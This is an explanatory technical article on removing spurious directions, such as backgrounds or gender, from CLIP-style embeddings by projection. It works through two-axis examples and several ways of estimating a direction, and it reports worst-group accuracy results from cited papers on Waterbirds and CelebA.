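# Editing foundation model embeddings to remove spurious directions

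## Embeddings, spurious directions and what an edit does

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developer trains once on broad data and other people reuse for their own tasks. Much of that reuse relies on the model's encoder, which turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding is a vector that represents a point in a space with several hundred dimensions, and training places inputs with similar content close together in that space. One group sorting photographs of birds and another sorting photographs of trucks can each train a small classifier on embeddings from the same encoder, without changing the encoder.

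However, these classifiers also share the embedding's flaws. If the embedding encodes a misleading cue, such as a logo in the corner of a photograph, each classifier can come to rely on it. Editing the embedding is meant to fix this for all the classifiers at once, by finding and removing the part that carries the cue and leaving the rest unchanged.

### How classifiers use an embedding

Most of the research on such edits uses CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Each model has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which output vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained the encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Cosine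 similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs.

This makes it possible to classify images without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", embeds the prompts and the image, and chooses the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. Used this way, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. As Radford and colleagues point out, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Changing a prompt's embedding therefore changes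 the classifier without changing any images.

The other common choice, a linear probe, does need labelled examples. It is a linear classifier fitted to the embeddings of a frozen encoder. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023), for example, uses logistic regression. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, a probe fitted to the full training set beat the zero-shot classifier by 10 to 25 percentage points. But a probe learns whatever correlations its training set contains, including those that don't hold in other data.

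### Spurious features and worst-group accuracy

A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the label in some data but is not a valid reason for it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those introduced by data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The survey also notes that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task is to sort photographs by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird is spurious, so an edit that helps bird classification can harm habitat classification when both tasks use the same encoder.

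A model shows the Clever Hans effect when it gets the right answer by using a spurious feature. The effect is named after Hans, a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions. The horse failed when it could not see a face.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found the effect in encoders before any classifier was built on them. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on embeddings of chest X-rays from PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The images were 2,597 older scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 535 from a mixed collection on GitHub. Accuracy, balanced across the two classes, was 88.6%. On the GitHub images alone it was 75.2%, and the classifier raised a false alarm on 40% of the negative cases. Because the NIH scans are all negative,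 any classifier trained on the merged dataset could use an image's source as a clue to its label. But the researchers also examined the encoder without the classifier, using a technique that traces the similarity of two images to pairs of regions in them. They found that PubMedCLIP represented COVID-positive scans as similar because of text annotations that appeared on both.

A logo in the corner also contributed to the similarity that the general-purpose CLIP computed between images of garbage trucks. When Kauffmann and colleagues pasted the logo onto every truck image, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two encoders trained without text relied on the truck itself. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training task, because text inside an image is very useful for matching the image to a caption.

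Researchers mostly measure such failures on two test sets, Waterbirds and CelebA, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) set up. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. CelebA is an existing collection of celebrity faces, for which the paper uses hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Each combination of label and spurious feature forms a group.

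| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Label | waterbird or landbird | blond or dark hair |
| Spurious feature | water or land background | male or female |
| Groups | waterbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on water, landbird on land | blond women, blond men, dark-haired women, dark-haired men |
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 |
| Smallest group | 56 waterbirds on land | 1,387 blond men |

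Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It can be far below the average because the hard groups are small. Waterbirds on land, for example, make up just over 1% of the Waterbirds training set. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the usual way, and it averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

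CLIP has the same problem without any task training. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large ViT-L/14 version has a zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds of 83.7% on average and 31.9% on the worst group. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) reports 84.4% and 45.3% for the same version. The worst-group scores differ by 13 points before any editing, probably because the prompts were worded differently, so it makes little sense to compare an edited score from one paper with an unedited score from another.

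Linear probes on this model do better than zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, with 65.9% worst-group accuracy in the figures that Chuang and colleagues reproduce. On CelebA they do much worse, with 28.3% against 72.8% for zero-shot. The CelebA probe seems to have learned the link between hair and gender from its own training images. A probe can therefore rely on a spurious feature that is easy to read off the embedding, even when the encoder itself has no strong bias toward it.

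### A worked example on two axes

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first stands for bird type, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. The second stands for background, positive for water and negative for land. The waterbird prompt has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The first number is larger because the prompt is mainly about the bird, and the second is positive because waterbirds and water so often occur together in the training data. The landbird prompt has the embedding (−0.8, −0.6), and a photograph of a waterbird on land has the embedding (0.5, −0.8).

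The waterbird score is the dot product of prompt and image:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times (-0.8) = 0.40 - 0.48 = -0.08$$

The landbird score is +0.08, so the classifier answers "landbird". The bird counted in the right direction and the background outweighed it. Now delete the background axis from both prompts, which leaves (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0). The waterbird score becomes 0.40, the landbird score −0.40, and the answer is right. (CLIP would also rescale the vectors to length 1, which changes the size of these scores but not their sign.)

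The same sum for one photograph from each group shows what the edit costs. A positive score means that the classifier answers "waterbird".

| Photograph | Embedding | Waterbird score before | Waterbird score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Waterbird on land | (0.5, −0.8) | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Landbird on water | (−0.5, 0.8) | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| Landbird on land | (−0.5, −0.8) | −0.88 | −0.40 |

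The edit corrects the predictions for both rare groups. The two typical photographs are still classified correctly but lose more than half their margin, because the background was helping to classify them. With noisier embeddings, some typical photographs would be misclassified, and average accuracy could fall while accuracy on the worst group improves.

Removing the background component from the image embeddings instead of the prompt embeddings gives exactly the same scores, because the background term in each score is a product of the two components and is zero if either one is. But editing the image embeddings changes the input to every downstream classifier, while editing the prompt embeddings fixes only this one.

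Chuang and colleagues found this bias in real prompts by measuring the cosine similarity between class prompts and prompts for the spurious features. The landbird prompt scored 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water, while the waterbird prompt scored 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water. For CelebA, the blond prompt scored 0.85 with "female" and 0.77 with "male".

The image embeddings also have a large background component. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) reports similarities between CLIP embeddings of UrbanCars, a vehicle dataset with two spurious features, the background and a second object placed in the scene. The mean similarity was 0.630 for two images with the same class and background, 0.589 when only the background differed, and 0.584 when only the class differed. By that measure, changing the background moves an embedding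 about as far as changing the class.

### The assumption that a concept is a direction

In the example, background had its own axis, but the coordinates of a real embedding aren't labeled by concept. Every edit of this kind therefore assumes that a concept occupies a direction, or a subspace of a few dimensions, that we can find and remove.

The idea comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* takes its title from an analogy that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found in an embedding trained on Google News. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation in the differences. They then removed that direction from words that should be gender-neutral, such as "receptionist", and kept it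 in words such as "queen". (They credit a writer named Schmidt with independently proposing to remove gender dimensions.) This selectivity depends on being able to list the words to edit. The images that an encoder will receive can't be listed in advance, so an edit to image embeddings usually applies to all of them.

The assumption partly holds for images. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested whether embeddings are sums of separate parts, one for each concept such as shape or colour, in CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect sum, the models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.1. This is encouraging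 for removing one concept while keeping the others, though a good part of the embedding does not fit the sum.

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025) approximates embeddings as sums of a few learned directions. Repeating the training left the common directions nearly unchanged, but the rare and specific ones could change drastically. The direction for a spurious feature, such as a ruler in a medical photograph, may well be one of the rare ones.

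A direction may also be valid only for one sort of picture. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether the step from clean to dirty is the same for a kitchen as for a carpet. Across 46 vision encoders, directions were almost always consistent within one sort of image. They carried over detectably to other sorts in 52% of cases for clean to dirty, 82% for ancient to modern and only 18% for dry to wet, where "detectably" means only better than random pairs of images. CLIP-type models did better than models trained on fixed class labels. Still, a background direction estimated from photographs of birds may not remove the background from photographs of cars.

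If the concept shares its subspace with useful features, the edit also removes some of those. In the two-axis example, suppose the deleted direction is (0.6, 0.8), which leans towards bird type. The waterbird prompt shrinks to (0.224, −0.168), and the ordinary photograph of a waterbird on water now scores −0.02 and is classified as a landbird.

### From a suspected feature to a tested edit

The first step is to name the spurious feature, which can be the hardest part. Several methods ask a language model to guess likely biases from the class names. This works for a car on a city street, but not for the second object in UrbanCars, which the dataset's makers inserted artificially and which general knowledge would not suggest. Mertia and colleagues instead look for pairs of images from different classes that the encoder places very close together, so they don't need to name the feature. Their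 method then learns a linear map that moves the images in each pair apart. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared a spurious feature, compared with 18.1% of all cross-class pairs.

For edits that target a named feature, the next step is to estimate the feature's direction from prompts or example images. The choice of edit then depends largely on the resources available.

| What is available | Edit it allows | What the edit changes |
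|---|---|---|
| A text description of the feature | Delete the described direction from the class prompts, or move image embeddings along it | One zero-shot classifier, or the image embeddings |
| Images labelled for the feature | Concept erasure, after which a stated class of predictors can no longer recover the feature | Every embedding |
| Explanations of what the model responds to | Suppress the units or learned concepts that carry the feature | The encoder or its embeddings |
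| Access to internal layers | Remove attention heads or other internal components | The encoder itself |

A text description requires the least data of these, since the edit by Chuang and colleagues needs no images or labels. But the edit changes only the text embeddings, so it has no effect on a linear probe, which doesn't use the prompts, and it can't be used with a model that has no text encoder.

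Explanations of a model's decisions can replace labels for the spurious feature. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a model's internal activity into concepts, ranks them by their influence on the decision and suppresses the top ones. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, without such labels or retraining. Kauffmann and colleagues used explanations to find that CLIP relied on text, then removed the components of an early layer that responded most to it and left the later classifiers unchanged.

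The last step is to test the result, and the choice of baseline matters a good deal. On the UrbanCars images where both spurious features point to the wrong class, Mertia and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 0% for unedited zero-shot CLIP and 38.7% for a linear probe trained on unedited embeddings. One text-guided edit, given correct descriptions of both features, raised the zero-shot classifier's accuracy to 30.7%, still below that of the probe.

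## Estimating the direction to remove

An edit can only be as good as its estimate of the direction. If the estimated direction is 45 degrees off, removing it leaves about 70% of the feature's effect in the embedding and also removes other information.

Researchers estimate the direction from four main sources: the embedding of a text prompt, the difference between the mean embeddings of images with and without the spurious feature, the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect the feature, and pairs of images that differ only in the feature.

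### Text prompts and the image-text gap

Estimating the direction from a prompt such as "a photo with a water background" requires no images, and a language model can name the spurious feature, as in *PRISM* (2025). But using that direction to edit image embeddings relies on CLIP's text and image encoders representing water in the same way, which they do only approximately.

*Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap mainly to captions, which name the most salient objects and leave out most of what an image contains. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) produced a gap without captions in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They trained two image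 encoders with identical starting weights to match altered versions of the same handwritten digit. When the loss function's temperature was as low as it is at the end of CLIP's training, the two sets of embeddings separated almost immediately.

Part of the gap is a constant offset, which is easy to remove. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models an embedding as the mean of its kind plus a part for the concept that images and texts share:

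$$v_{\text{water, text}} = \mu_{\text{text}} + v_{\text{water}}, \qquad v_{\text{water, image}} = \mu_{\text{image}} + v_{\text{water}}$$

The offset $\mu_{\text{text}}$ can make up most of a single prompt's embedding, so deleting the direction of one raw prompt would also delete much of the offset. For example, the landbird prompt that Chuang and colleagues measured was almost as similar to water as to land, so most of the similarity had little to do with the background. To avoid this, *Hide and Seek* first subtracts the average embedding of a large set of generic words. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) does the same with the 13,000 most frequent words in a caption dataset, and centres the image embeddings on their own mean. Subtracting the embedding of a "land background" prompt from that of a "water background" prompt also works,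 because $\mu_{\text{text}}$ cancels.

The rest of the mismatch is harder to fix. Schrodi and colleagues found that shifting the image and text embeddings closer together did not improve performance, partly because the two sets are arranged differently. They ranked each class's neighbours by closeness, once with image embeddings and once with text embeddings, and measured how often the two rankings disagreed about the order of a pair. For CLIP, the rankings disagreed on 34% of pairs on a dataset with 10 classes. On datasets with 100 classes, they disagreed on about 50%, as two unrelated rankings would.

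Backgrounds are probably among the worst cases for estimating a direction from text prompts. The caption of a photograph of a duck on a lake may well mention only the duck, so the text encoder learns about water mostly from captions in which water matters. A prompt's embedding can also encode content the prompt doesn't mention. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, found that "a photo of a camel" was more similar to desert images than to pasture images, although none of the images contained a camel. The prompt "a photo of desert" was likewise closer to camels than to cows. The embedding of a water prompt may therefore contain some information about waterbirds, and removing its direction would remove some of that information too.

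### Comparing prompts with images

Dai and Joshi also compared the two sources on Waterbirds. They deleted one vector from each test image's embedding, then classified the image zero-shot. They chose the vector according to the image's true background, which a real user wouldn't know, so the results show how well each source could work at best.

| Vector deleted | Worst-group accuracy, CLIP ViT | Worst-group accuracy, CLIP ResNet |
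|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Prompt for land or a body of water | 17.5% | 26.6% |
| Prompt for the specific scene, such as a lake | 46.6% | 44.2% |
| One random photograph of land or water | 54.8% | 66.8% |
| One random photograph of the specific scene | 57.9% | 71.3% |

The broad prompt made results worse, while a single photograph worked better than even the specific prompt. However, using photographs lowered average accuracy by 3 to 11 points.

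On CelebA, Dai and Joshi used a linear probe for blond hair and deleted the embedding of either a gender prompt or a bald celebrity. With the ViT model, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 68.3% with the prompt for the correct gender and to 83.9% with a bald person of that gender. A prompt made of random characters reached 61.7%, the same as the prompt for the wrong gender. Much of the gain from text therefore seems to have come from something all prompts share rather than from their meaning.

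Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, also got better results from mean image embeddings than from prompts. In *From What to How* (2025), however, class directions taken from text were more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. Image-based directions pick up correlations in the images used to estimate them. But the text directions did much worse with ambiguous words such as "crane" and with writing inside images, which makes text a poor source for the direction of a caption or a watermark.

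### The difference of means

The simplest way to estimate the direction from images is to subtract the mean embedding of images without the feature from the mean embedding of images with it. The result also includes any other average difference between the two sets of embeddings.

In the earlier two-axis example, the first number stands for bird type (±0.5) and the second for background (±0.8). If the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each appear on their usual background, the mean embedding is (0.45, 0.8) for photographs on water and (−0.45, −0.8) for those on land. The difference between these means is (0.9, 1.6), which leans 29 degrees from the background axis towards bird type. Removing this direction from the waterbird prompt reduces the score of an ordinary waterbird on water from 0.88 to 0.02, whereas removing the exact background direction would reduce it to 0.40.

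If the images have class labels, the remedy is to compute the difference separately for waterbirds and landbirds and average the two. In the example this gives (0, 1.6), which points along the background axis. But the estimate relies on the rare groups, which may have only a few dozen images.

The direction can be estimated from pairs of images that differ only in the spurious feature. The estimate is the average change in the embedding when the feature is added. Class, lighting and camera are the same within each pair, so their effects cancel. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so someone has to make them by pasting the feature in or editing it out.

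### Why classifier weights can point the wrong way

Another common method trains a linear classifier to tell images with the feature from images without it, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. The result is one kind of concept activation vector, a direction in a network's activations estimated from examples with and without a concept. (An embedding is the activations at the encoder's output.)

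Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that these weights answer a different question. Let $a_i$ be the activations for image $i$, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the image has the feature and 0 if not. Ridge regression, a typical linear method, finds the weights, which they call a filter, by predicting the label from the activations:

$$h^{\text{filter}}:\ \min_{h,\,b} \sum_i \left(t_i - h^\top a_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$$

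Here $b$ is a constant and $\lambda$ penalizes large weights. Their alternative, the pattern, predicts the activations from the label:

$$h^{\text{pattern}}:\ \min_{h,\,b} \sum_i \left\lVert a_i - t_i h - b \right\rVert^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h^{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\sigma_t^2} = \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}$$

In the second formula, $b$ is a vector, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the label, and $\bar a_+$ and $\bar a_-$ are the mean activations with and without the feature. With yes-or-no labels, the pattern is the difference between these two means.

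The two differ because a classifier benefits from cancelling noise. Suppose a ruler adds 1 to the first coordinate and nothing to the second, while lighting moves both coordinates up or down together. The second coordinate reflects the lighting but not the ruler, so a good classifier subtracts some of it from the first.

Pahde and colleagues derive how much. If the lighting noise has variance 1 along the diagonal and each coordinate has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best weights are proportional to

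$$\left(1,\ -\frac{0.5}{\sigma^2 + 0.5}\right)$$

For $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ this is (1, −0.83), about 40 degrees from the ruler's true direction (1, 0). Deleting it makes this classifier's score constant but leaves 64% of the shift that the ruler causes, which another classifier could still detect. The pattern remains (1, 0) on average because the lighting is unrelated to the ruler.

Rescaling causes a similar problem. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 correctly multiplies that entry of the pattern by 10, but it divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalized logistic regression by 10.

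In tests with artificial features in skin images, hand X-rays and synthetic birds, the pattern was closer to the true direction at every convolutional layer of one network, but the filter separated the two sets of images better. Pahde and colleagues therefore suggest that filters may be better for detecting whether a feature is present.

### How close the estimates come

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared two estimates of the direction, the pattern and the classifier weights, on images of skin lesions. They cut light reflections out of real images, overlaid them on 1,000 clean ones and recorded how the activations changed. They then averaged the cosine between each change and the estimated direction. In a ResNet18, the average was 0.617 for the pattern and 0.343 for the classifier weights. For a green box added to synthetic bird scenes, the averages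 were 0.824 and 0.101.

These directions came from the generated pairs. Bareeva and colleagues also estimated them from images that already had the artifact and others that didn't, which is what most users would have:

| Network and feature | Pattern, generated pairs | Weights, generated pairs | Pattern, existing images | Weights, existing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, green box | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.563 | 0.042 |
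| ResNet18, reflection | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| ResNet18, band-aid | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 0.655 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |

With generated pairs, the pattern always scores higher than the other method. With existing images, its advantage usually shrinks, and it disappears for the skin artifacts in EfficientNet-B0. For the green box in that network, however, the pattern still scored 0.854, against 0.002 for the other method. Both methods produce band-aid directions that are close to useless in EfficientNet-B0. A likely reason is that band-aids appear mostly beside one type of benign mole, so the difference of means also captures the mole.

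Even the good scores are modest. If a change has a cosine of 0.617 with the deleted direction, 79% of its length remains after the deletion, and at 0.343, 94% remains. Not all of what remains is due to estimation error, since the same artifact changes different images in different ways and no single direction can match them all. The reference is also imperfect because a pasted object hides whatever is behind it, as when the green box sometimes covered the bird's beak. These networks were trained for the task in question, so the figures for a shared encoder may differ.

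### How many images

A difference of means also has sampling error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that its variance, added up over all coordinates, is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/N$. Here $N$ is the number of images without the feature and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. Doubling $N$ halves the error. If every coordinate is equally noisy, doubling the number of dimensions doubles it. (Embeddings rescaled to length 1 are an exception, because their total variance can't exceed 1.)

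Experiments on image, text and tabular data, and with CLIP, showed roughly the same $1/N$ decline for classifier weights. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means for bias mitigation, with $N$ as large as resources allow, because it was the most stable method for a given amount of computation, though a stable method can still give the wrong direction.

Their formula treats the images with the feature as fixed. For a rare artifact, those images are the main source of error, and counting both sets gives

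$$\text{expected squared error} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_+)}{n_+} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_-)}{n_-}$$

The UrbanCars similarities from Mertia and colleagues give a sense of scale. Images with the same class and background have a similarity of 0.630, which implies a total variance of about 1 − 0.630 = 0.37. When only the background differs, the similarity drops to 0.589, which implies a background shift with a squared length of about 2 × (0.630 − 0.589) = 0.082. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is then approximately √(0.082 / (0.082 + expected error)). The last column repeats this calculation for a feature that moves the embedding half as far.

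| Images with the feature | Images without it | Cosine, background | Cosine, weaker feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Adding images without the feature helps at first, but ten examples of a small artifact are too few no matter how many clean images you add. These figures also assume that the two sets differ only in the feature.

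### How many directions

A feature with two values, such as land or water, needs one direction if it is represented linearly, and a feature with $k$ values needs at most $k - 1$. In practice, a background varies in more ways than its label records. Dai and Joshi deleted the embeddings of random nature photographs before applying a linear probe, without using the test image's true background. With the ViT model, increasing the number of photographs from 1 to 20 raised worst-group accuracy from 77.7% to 82.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 95.0%. With the ResNet model, worst-group accuracy peaked at three photographs, and average accuracy fell by more than five points.

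Removing extra directions can greatly reduce accuracy if they overlap with the classes. When Bareeva and colleagues deleted the directions of ten background objects from a VGG16 network that distinguishes ten synthetic bird species, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 4.6%. It is safer to start with one direction and add another only if worst-group accuracy improves on images not used in the estimate.

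### Rare artifacts

For an artifact with only a few dozen examples, the best approach is usually to cut the artifact out of those images, paste the cutouts onto many clean images from every class, and average the changes in the embedding. The cutouts should go where the artifact appears in real images, because earlier work cited by Wenkmann and Garreau found that a concept's direction can depend on its position in the image. The variety of cutouts matters more than the number of composites, because pasting one ruler onto 1,000 images still provides only one example of a ruler.

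If the artifact can't be pasted onto clean images, the clean images should at least match the images with the artifact in class and, ideally, in camera and clinic. A text prompt is a reasonable fallback for artifacts that captions often mention, but less so for a gel bubble or a lens reflection.

Two checks take little effort. The first is to split the distinct artifacts into two halves, estimate a direction from each, and compute the cosine between them. A low cosine means there are too few examples or the artifact has no single direction. The second is to rank clean images along the direction and look at the top ones. When Bareeva and colleagues did this for reflections, they found pale skin and white patches, which could matter for the diagnosis.

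## Projecting out directions described by text prompts

Prompts give a rougher estimate of a direction than images do, but they take almost no effort to produce, so many edits to zero-shot classifiers start from them. Later work builds on a method from Chuang and colleagues, who took the projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used on word vectors and applied it to CLIP's class prompts. Their plain projection projects out the embeddings of prompts that describe the spurious feature. Their calibrated projection also uses pairs of prompts that name the same class with different values of the feature. The calibrated version does much better than the plain one on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it has failed on some datasets that other researchers have since tried.

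### The projection matrix

The user first writes prompts that describe the spurious feature. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues wrote eight, including "This is a land background" and "This is a picture of an ocean". For CelebA they wrote six, including "A photo of a man" and "A photo of a female celebrity". The embeddings of these prompts become the columns of a matrix $A$, which defines the orthogonal projection

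$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

When $P_0$ acts on a vector $z$, the factor $A^\top$ takes the dot product of $z$ with each spurious prompt's embedding. The factor $(A^\top A)^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between the prompts, since similar prompts such as "forest" and "wood" would otherwise count much of the same content twice. Multiplying by $A$ then gives the part of $z$ that is a linear combination of the spurious prompt embeddings, and $P_0$ subtracts that part from $z$. For a single prompt whose embedding $a$ has length 1, $P_0 z = z - (a \cdot z)\,a$.

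The edited classifier replaces each class prompt $t$ with $P_0 t$. With eight prompts, $P_0$ completely removes eight directions if none is a combination of the others. This includes the small difference between "forest" and "wood", which may be mostly noise, so adding near-synonyms to the list isn't harmless.

### Why the images can stay as they are

$P_0$ is symmetric, so $P_0^\top = P_0$. It is also idempotent, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $P_0P_0 = P_0$. For any class prompt $t$ and image embedding $x$, these two properties give

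$$(P_0t)\cdot x \;=\; t\cdot(P_0x) \;=\; (P_0t)\cdot(P_0x)$$

Editing the prompts, the images or both produces the same dot product. The equation shows that this holds for any number of deleted directions, not only in the earlier two-axis example.

Rescaling the edited vectors to length 1 complicates this. Rescaling an image embedding multiplies all of that image's class scores by the same number, so the predicted class doesn't change, although the ranking of different images for one prompt can. Rescaling the prompts can change the prediction, because the classes lose different amounts in the projection. For example, the landbird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the land prompt, and the waterbird prompt had 0.65. Deleting the land prompt alone leaves them with lengths of

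$$\sqrt{1-0.75^2} = 0.66 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{1-0.65^2} = 0.76$$

Rescaling then multiplies the landbird scores by 1.51 and the waterbird scores by 1.32. This alone could switch an image's classification from waterbird to landbird if the two scores were close. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which convention the paper used for its published numbers.

### Calibrating with pairs of prompts

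A handful of prompts may describe a background badly or incompletely. To improve the estimate, Chuang and colleagues use pairs of prompts that should have the same embedding once the spurious feature is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If $S$ is the set of pairs and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings in one pair, the calibrated matrix minimizes

$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2$$

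The first term keeps $P$ close to the plain projection, and the second penalizes any distance that remains between the two members of a pair. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance. Write $d = z_i - z_j$ for the difference within a pair, and let $C$ be the average of $dd^\top$ over all the pairs. Setting the derivative to zero then gives a closed-form solution, so the method needs no training:

$$P^* = P_0\,(I+\lambda C)^{-1}$$

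The inverse shrinks the directions in which an embedding changes when only the spurious feature changes. It doesn't change the directions in which the prompts in each pair agree, which should contain most of the class information because both prompts name the class.

Calibration shrinks a direction more when the paired prompts differ more along it. If $s$ is the mean squared difference between pair members along one of the principal directions of the differences, the inverse multiplies a prompt's component in that direction by $1/(1+\lambda s)$. Chuang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1,000 for classification, so a prompt keeps 1% of its component along a direction with $s = 0.1$, half with $s = 0.001$, and 99% with $s = 0.00001$. Calibration is thus close to a second projection with a soft threshold, but unlike $P_0$ it leaves directions in which the prompts barely differ mostly unchanged.

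The same inverse also solves the slightly different problem of finding the vector nearest to the original "doctor" embedding that is about equally similar to "male doctor" and "female doctor". Because $P^*$ is generally not symmetric, editing the prompts with $P^*$ is equivalent to editing the images with its transpose. It is also generally not idempotent, so editing both sides would apply the shrinking twice.

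Two pairs of prompts were enough for CelebA, one describing a male and a female celebrity with dark hair and the other a male and a female celebrity with blond hair. For Waterbirds, the pairs came from five sentences per class, such as "This is a picture of a landbird in the forest". Without the class names in the prompts, worst-group accuracy with the calibrated method fell from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA. This fits Dai and Joshi's earlier finding that the embedding of a background prompt also encodes the animals that usually appear there. When both prompts in a pair name the class, much of this extra content should cancel.

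### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Chuang and colleagues tested both versions on two CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with the larger ViT-L/14. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Model and test set | Unedited | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% (77.3%) | 48.1% (83.6%) | 74.0% (78.7%) |
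| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3% (84.4%) | 61.4% (86.4%) | 68.8% (84.5%) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% (82.3%) | 61.4% (86.4%) | 82.2% (84.4%) |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% (87.6%) | 71.1% (87.0%) | 76.1% (86.2%) |

The Waterbirds entry for plain projection with ViT-L/14 is doubtful because the paper prints identical figures for ResNet-50 on CelebA. The CelebA result appears again in the paper's comparison of the method's components, so the Waterbirds entry is more likely to be the copying error. *PRISM* lists the Waterbirds entry as 45.3%, with the same average of 86.4%, but 45.3% is also the unedited score in the original table, so this could be a mistake too. It is safest not to rely on the apparent 16-point gain.

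Plain projection did not help on CelebA. With ResNet-50, it lowered the worst group's score by 14.5 points while raising the average by 4. Calibration improved the worst group's score in all four settings.

Adding $P_0$ to calibration helped much more on Waterbirds than on CelebA. With ResNet-50, it raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 74.0% on Waterbirds, but only from 81.6% to 82.2% on CelebA. Chuang and colleagues suggest that gender, the spurious attribute in CelebA, is relatively easy to describe in prompts, so the pairs capture it well on their own. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 200 had little effect, lowering worst-group accuracy by 2.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA.

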